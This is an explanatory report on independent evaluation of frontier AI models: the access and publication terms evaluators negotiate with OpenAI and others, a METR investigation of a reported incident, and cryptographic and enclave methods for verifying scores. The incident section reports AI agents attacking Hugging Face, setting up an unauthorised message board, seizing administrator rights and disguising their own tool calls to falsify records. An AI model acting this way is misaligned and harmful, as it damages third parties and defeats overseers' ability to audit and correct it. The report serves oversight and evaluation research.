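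METR has worked under different terms within one year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than it had received in earlier evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the public post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew that OpenAI could have changed the text but couldn't tell whether it had.

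The terms were stricter in one respect for a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed. Letting evaluators reveal that something is missing would do the developer little harm, since the text itself would stay secret, and readers would learn where the evidence may be incomplete.

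The two researchers had access to internal code and documents, but an escort accompanied them and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves the evaluator without its own records if someone later questions its findings. The contract could therefore require the developer to keep the logs for a fixed period and let the evaluator take hashes of them off-site.

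A developer may also offer a statement in place of evidence. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was more useful than none, because a false one could later embarrass OpenAI, but METR could not use it to check how OpenAI had run its tests.

Evaluators that refuse payment from developers avoid one conflict of interest but still have others. METR takes no fees from developers for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models and depends on good relations with the companies it examines. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. This concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions.

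### Why developers limit access

Security is the strongest reason for restricting access. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model or inspect its filters may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and someone could steal or leak that information. A version of a model that does not refuse harmful requests is also dangerous if someone who would misuse it gets access.

Developers also want to protect their intellectual property. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and training records may show a competitor how to copy a method. Many evaluators work for several developers, so they may unintentionally pass on what they learn. CNA, citing Reuters, reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Sharing records of real conversations also raises privacy concerns, because the users did not agree to let an outside organisation read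 them. The developer's staff also have to prepare the data, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can manage most of these risks. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts with only the permissions they need, and record every file the evaluators open. Companies in other industries already use supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. The comparison is reasonable, but Charnock and colleagues do not test whether these measures would stop a determined thief from taking an AI developer's secrets.

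Evaluators object that the developer's restrictions also affect the result. A short test with little access is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so protecting secrets can make a model look safer than it is. A developer that chooses which records and staff evaluators can consult can also steer an investigation away from problems without intending to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues for interviewing employees because they help outside researchers find their blind spots.

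### Checking OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records of what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

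OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The researchers reported gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days on site. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

METR's agreed scope was seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report on the incident, which it had not seen before publication. Its work is therefore not a general endorsement of OpenAI's account.

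The researchers had two main sources, a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only 2 million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all.

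**Completeness.** For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that took part in less obvious ways. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set.

METR then tested the larger collection by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, it estimated that it held a little over 90 per cent of that activity. Even if all 100 messages had matched, about 3 per cent could still have been missing. Other evaluators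 could use the same method whenever they have two sets of records from different parts of a system.

The agents had tried to falsify the records. METR estimated that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately disguised. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a successful attempt to erase evidence might have left no trace. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them change or delete messages. METR thinks they probably did not alter the board significantly but cannot rule it out. Hashes computed after such a change could not reveal it, so if the tested system might reach its own logs, the developer needs to copy them continuously to a place the system cannot reach.

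**Reliance on AI agents.** The three researchers could not read the material themselves, so they assigned most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint expressed in the transcripts they read, which could make deceptive behaviour seem more innocent. One summary did not make clear that the action it described was plainly malicious.

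GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found no case of the model lying during the analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the confidential transcripts. METR thinks people with enough time would have avoided most of the errors the agents made in the analysis, but could not have finished a similar investigation in the time available.

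The researchers also could not reproduce the behaviour with the main model involved. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The researchers could therefore establish much about what the agents did, but could not test how often the model would do it again. According to The Decoder, METR believes that to investigate such an incident thoroughly, investigators must be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also recommends that developers experiment with removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

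**Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Unlike in the monitoring review, METR could state whether the redactions had removed anything important. It wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Outsiders therefore cannot recompute METR's counts or check most of its interpretations, but they know which parts they are taking on trust.

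### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement, which describes the four projects as follows:

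| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
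| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal workings of the models |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can encourage reward hacking. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its chosen run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second, broader assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not settled its scope.

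Apollo will have six researchers inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. One claim it will examine is that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developer's control during internal use. A single clear example would disprove this, but confirming it would require nearly complete records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, states that OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but may not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo finds no attempt at subversion, the result will apply only to the models, periods and records it could examine.

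Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it may suggest others. It cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence reduces the risk of publishing rumours, but an employee's true account may never reach the public if OpenAI does not confirm it and Apollo cannot obtain the supporting documents.

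Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, its staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' full reasoning and many earlier transcripts. OpenAI has to approve each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space.

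Transluce controls the content of its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Excluding those results could leave out the most important findings, because developers often use their most capable models internally before release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Other readers will depend on Transluce to explain how the omissions affected its conclusions.

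Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may suggest independence, but the takeover approach is still relevant when weighing Goodfire's findings.

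### The September promise and METR's October proposal

The November agreements fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. An employee might learn about a problem by chance from a colleague or a message, but an assessor with a fixed list of records and contacts is much less likely to come across anything unexpected.

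METR had set out a more ambitious plan in October. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and simulation tools. The plan was for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, while the November agreement covers one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement's scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Evaluators can examine one run closely, but they would need a broader survey to show the public whether a problem is common across a company's models.

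thezvi raises a different objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. A company could have good tests and monitors and still ignore their warnings before a release. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it disclosed in the article.

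In reply, OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. These replies answer part of the criticism, since focused access may be enough for the agreed questions, but they do not show that assessors have access like an employee's.

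Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, considers the METR project extremely narrow but thinks the collaborations are a reasonable first step. The publication terms are better than in some of METR's earlier work, because Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood could not do this in the monitoring review.

A dispute over dismissals at OpenAI may make its employees less willing to speak to assessors. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face review, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access,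 and asking colleagues why they had to after the public commitment. The three know the company first-hand but are also in a personal dispute with it. An assessor could reduce any reluctance among staff by getting OpenAI to promise in writing not to punish employees for answering questions within the agreed scope.

Anthropic's pledge of "employee-level access" deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's pledge. It does not specify who chooses which staff evaluators interview, which messages evaluators can read, or whether they can publish findings about unreleased models. The two companies' programmes can be compared only by the terms evaluators sign and the requests the companies refuse.

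OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. A voluntary agreement gives an evaluator little power if a developer refuses to hand over a record. Courts, however, can order companies to produce documents. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and what the state's attorney general describes as dozens of other cases of lost control. A lawsuit could therefore reveal more than an invited assessment, but the evidence would arrive much later and would concern the legal claims, so it may not answer a safety evaluator's questions.

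## Technical ways to verify a result without revealing the model or the test

A contract can let an evaluator see a developer's secrets if it agrees to keep them confidential, but sometimes neither side will accept that. If the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator won't share its questions, an outsider has no way to check the score. Cryptography and special hardware can partly solve this problem. The added cost ranges from almost nothing to many times that of the evaluation itself.

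### Commitments and sampled logs

A commitment is a hash that the holder of a file publishes in advance so that others can check, once the file is revealed, that it hasn't changed. An evaluator that has committed to its test set can't quietly drop questions that a favoured model failed.

Others can guess what a file contains, hash the guess and look for a match. To prevent this, the holder adds a long random string, called a salt, to each file before hashing it, and keeps the salt secret until it discloses the file.

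The two parties and an auditor could use commitments as follows:

1. Before the run, the evaluator publishes a salted hash of its test set, and the developer publishes one of its weights.
2. After the run, whoever holds the logs publishes a separate salted hash of each log.
3. Only then does the auditor draw log numbers at random.
4. The holder hands over those logs with their salts, and the auditor checks them. A log that the holder cannot produce counts as a failure.

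Suppose there are 5,000 logs and the holder has altered 2 per cent of them, or 100. If the auditor checks 150 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered log is about

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the auditor checks a random sample of 150 logs out of 5,000, the other 4,850 stay secret. Sampling works well for protecting a total score, because altering only a few logs can't change the total much, but it works badly when a single log matters. In a test for dangerous abilities, the holder of the logs might change only the one transcript in which the model succeeded, and the sample would include it only 3 per cent of the time. If the holder altered ten logs, the auditor would have to check about 1,300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

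The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise an altered log. The hashes don't expose changes made to a log before its hash was published, or runs that the holder never committed to, so the auditor still needs something to compare the logs with, such as the provider's own record of the calls.

Only someone who has the weights can check the hash that commits to them, so opening the commitment normally means revealing the weights. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs allow this check without showing the weights to the other party.

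### How a secure enclave runs a test

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other could use one for an evaluation:

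1. The auditor agrees the test program and dataset with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware measures the firmware and the image by hashing them, then signs these measurements together with the enclave's public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the hardware vendor's signature and compare the measurements with those of the published image, which anyone can rebuild from its source.
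4. The developer encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts its program and questions, so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything it has received, then runs the test in a sandbox that keeps the model and the test program away from the enclave's other functions.
6. A single total score leaves the enclave, with a signed attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, program and dataset. The enclave publishes both in a public log.

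Releasing only one number protects both parties. A score out of 1,000 can carry only about 10 bits of information, so a dishonest auditor's test program could leak very little of the weights through its result. The enclave also starts each session with empty memory and has no permanent storage, so the developer can't recover the questions afterwards.

The design includes an optional preparation step for models that are too large for the enclave. A first enclave converts the model to lower precision and signs a statement that the smaller version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model and rely on the audit of the smaller one. But the signature shows only where the smaller version came from, and the two may behave differently. In the researchers' tests, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU in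 the enclave and the 16-bit version scored 58.9 per cent on a GPU, though other differences in setup account for part of the gap.

### The cost of enclaves and the trust they require

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic chat.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
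|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

According to the paper's summary, the enclave took 2.2 times as long as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as long as a GPU. The table supports the first figure, but the 21.7 compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU. The enclave took about 48 times as long as the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a test that generated a million tokens would take more than six days, so this prototype is practical only for short answers.

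Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with GPUs that have enclave features, such as Nvidia's H100. When they wrote, such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Another approach lets an ordinary GPU do the heavy computation and has the enclave check it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) tests this for the attention step of Qwen3-14B. The enclave checked the calculations 11 to 20 times faster than it could do them itself. It caught every error the researchers planted and rejected no correct results. An attacker who knows the tolerance and stays just inside it would be harder to catch than these planted errors.

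An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware behind it. Both parties have to trust the vendor, and Nitro's vendor, Amazon, also owns the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite three published kinds of attack on enclave hardware: inferring secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, using malicious interrupts from the host machine, and making two memory addresses refer to the same place. A verifier can refuse attestations from versions with known flaws, but not from versions whose flaws are still undiscovered.

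Running the test on hardware from several vendors would let readers choose which vendor's attestation to believe, so one broken product would no longer undermine the result. But the weights and questions would then be inside every product, and a flaw in any one product could leak both.

Evaluation in enclaves is still at an early stage. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, used enclaves to audit a privately owned model in 2023. Schnabl and colleagues consider that work hard to generalise and reproduce, though they were presenting a rival design.

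### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it or trusting a hardware vendor. A zkSNARK is a short proof of this kind that the reader can check without exchanging messages with whoever made it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zkSNARKs to evaluations of many kinds of model, and they describe this work as the first end-to-end demonstration.

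The provider translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations and commits to the weights by publishing their hash. It then runs the model as usual on each test item and produces a proof that weights with the published hash turn that input into that output. Making the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, but checking the proof is quick.

How much the provider reveals depends on how it packages the proofs. The simplest package contains all the inputs, outputs and proofs, so readers can compute the score themselves and check for other patterns, such as worse results for one group of people. However, a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead publish only one further proof, which shows that all the individual proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score. In both cases, the proof reveals the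 general design of the model.

South and colleagues used public test data, but their method can also hide the questions. The evaluator would publish a hash of its dataset, and the proof would show that the score came from the dataset with that hash. A score on unknown questions means little by itself, so South and colleagues suggest using private tests to compare models, or having a regulator or company run a trusted private test.

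The early proofs were slow. Proving a single token from the largest language model that South and colleagues tested, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, took 46 minutes. A multiple-choice test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken 32 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte key file.

### The largest proofs by late 2026

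Proof systems built for language models soon handled models with billions of parameters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. The paper also cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

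Two systems from 2026 are much faster because they prove long stretches of text at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from MoonMath.ai and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic developed around the same time.

| | Sable | FlashProve, as described by Solberg |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
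| Speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What one proof covers | The whole reply, including random sampling and the stopping point | By default, only the token that follows the text |
| Weights hidden | No | Yes |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |

Sable is already cheap enough for some evaluations. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A test with 1,000 such requests would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights. Sable can therefore be used to check whether a host ran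 an open model, but it can't protect a developer's secrets.

FlashProve comes closer to what a developer of closed models needs. By default it proves one token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. At the reported speed, 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens would take about two and a half hours. However, it does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as complete. Its commitment to the weights supports at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is about commercial endpoints, describes a design whose secrecy does not weaken as the number of proofs grows. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

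Both systems produce proofs about a modified version of the model. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give different results on different machines, so both systems replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. A proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a developer that sells the ordinary version has to show separately that the two perform alike.

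Committing to the weights for such proofs takes longer than hashing a file. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about a model's training, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for 13 billion. Buyers should also ask whether a supplier measured its proving times or projected them. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) reports proofs of only about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a layer, but it has complete measurements only for layers much narrower than GPT-2's, and its GPT-2 figures are extrapolations.

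### Recomputing a sample of served answers

It takes less computation to have someone with the weights recalculate a few of the answers. The results seldom match exactly because machines round differently, so the checker has to allow for small discrepancies. The checker can work much faster than the provider did because it processes the whole finished text at once instead of generating it token by token.

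*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) verifies an answer using the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing the answer. Every 32 tokens, the provider stores the 128 largest activations from the last layer in compressed form, which takes 258 bytes. The checker recomputes them and compares the two sets. Each number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

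With the limit of 38 mismatches, the researchers report no false alarms and no missed cases in their tests. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. There were at least 67 when the provider had secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when it had used another model. The researchers chose the limits after analysing the errors in these experiments, so new models and hardware would be a stricter test.

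Activations can't show which model generated a text, because a dishonest provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, run the text once through the correct model and store the resulting activations. Small changes to the model, such as light fine-tuning or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, are also difficult to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out that TOPLOC misses changes that leave the last layer nearly intact, and reports 12 per cent better detection when someone adds noise to the model and 48 per cent better detection when someone forges the prompt.

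Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the tokens the provider's model chose. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in tests they did so more than 98 per cent of the time. Where they differ, the checker calculates how far the provider's token scored below its own choice. A tiny gap is probably due to rounding, while many large gaps suggest another model or different settings.

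The number of tokens needed to detect a deviation depends on its size. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, Token-DiFR separated a 4-bit model from the correct one almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting that the model's working memory was stored at 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect when honest providers used different GPUs, because the ordinary noise was larger. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs about two tokens to detect a 4-bit model, but like TOPLOC it can't verify how the provider chose the tokens.

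A check over several thousand tokens tests the batch as a whole, so it could miss a provider that used the wrong model for only a few answers. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an evaluator who gets a single alarm should run a second check before accusing the provider.

Outsiders can use Token-DiFR today on open models by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the need for a shared seed. But a provider could cheat by using the correct model only for temperature-0 requests. At higher temperatures, the provider has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose its sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

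*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of recomputation. The project trained a model with answers generated on computers it did not control. It used TOPLOC to check batches of answers, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. The computers' owners did not know which batches it would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

For a closed model, the checker must be someone the developer trusts with the weights, such as a government institute. The checker also sees the questions and answers, so the method alone keeps nothing secret from the checker. Running the checking program in an enclave could solve this, and the enclave would need to process only a sample of the answers.

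### Comparing the methods

| Method | What stays hidden | What it establishes | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes and sampling | Every file that the holder does not open | The opened files have not changed since the hash | Almost nothing | Ready to use |
| Secure enclave | The weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer | This model and test produced this score, if the hardware is sound | About 48 times a GPU in the 2025 prototype | Prototype with an 8-billion-parameter model |
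| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, and the questions if the proof includes them as secret data | This model produced these answers or this score, without trust in hardware | Tens of times the cost of running the model in the fastest systems | Research systems, with short texts |
| Recomputation | Nothing from the checker, but the weights from everyone else | The answers fit the claimed model within a tolerance | One fast pass over each checked answer | In use with open models |

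An evaluator with a short multiple-choice test could reasonably try an enclave or a proof. Neither is practical yet for an agent that works through millions of tokens and uses outside tools. The best available approach for such an agent is to combine committed logs, random sampling and a trusted checker.

None of these methods shows that the test is valid. If the answer key contains errors, the enclave will sign the wrong score and the proof will confirm it. Kirgis and colleagues could not have found the faulty airline tasks by reading transcripts if an enclave had released only the total score. The test program could reduce this problem by also releasing the number of refusals, empty answers and answers cut off by the length limit. The parties would have to agree on these figures beforehand, since each one reveals a little more information.

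A proof about the tested model also does not apply to the model that customers use, unless something connects the two. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a second enclave loads the model for customers, stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the public log, and signs each answer. South and colleagues propose a cheaper link, in which a customer can challenge the provider to prove that an earlier answer came from weights with the published hash. If a provider used another model for 5 per cent of its answers, 59 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

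A safety score applies to the deployed product only if the link also covers the system prompt, tools and safety filters. One way to cover the system prompt and filters is to include them in the software that the enclave measures.
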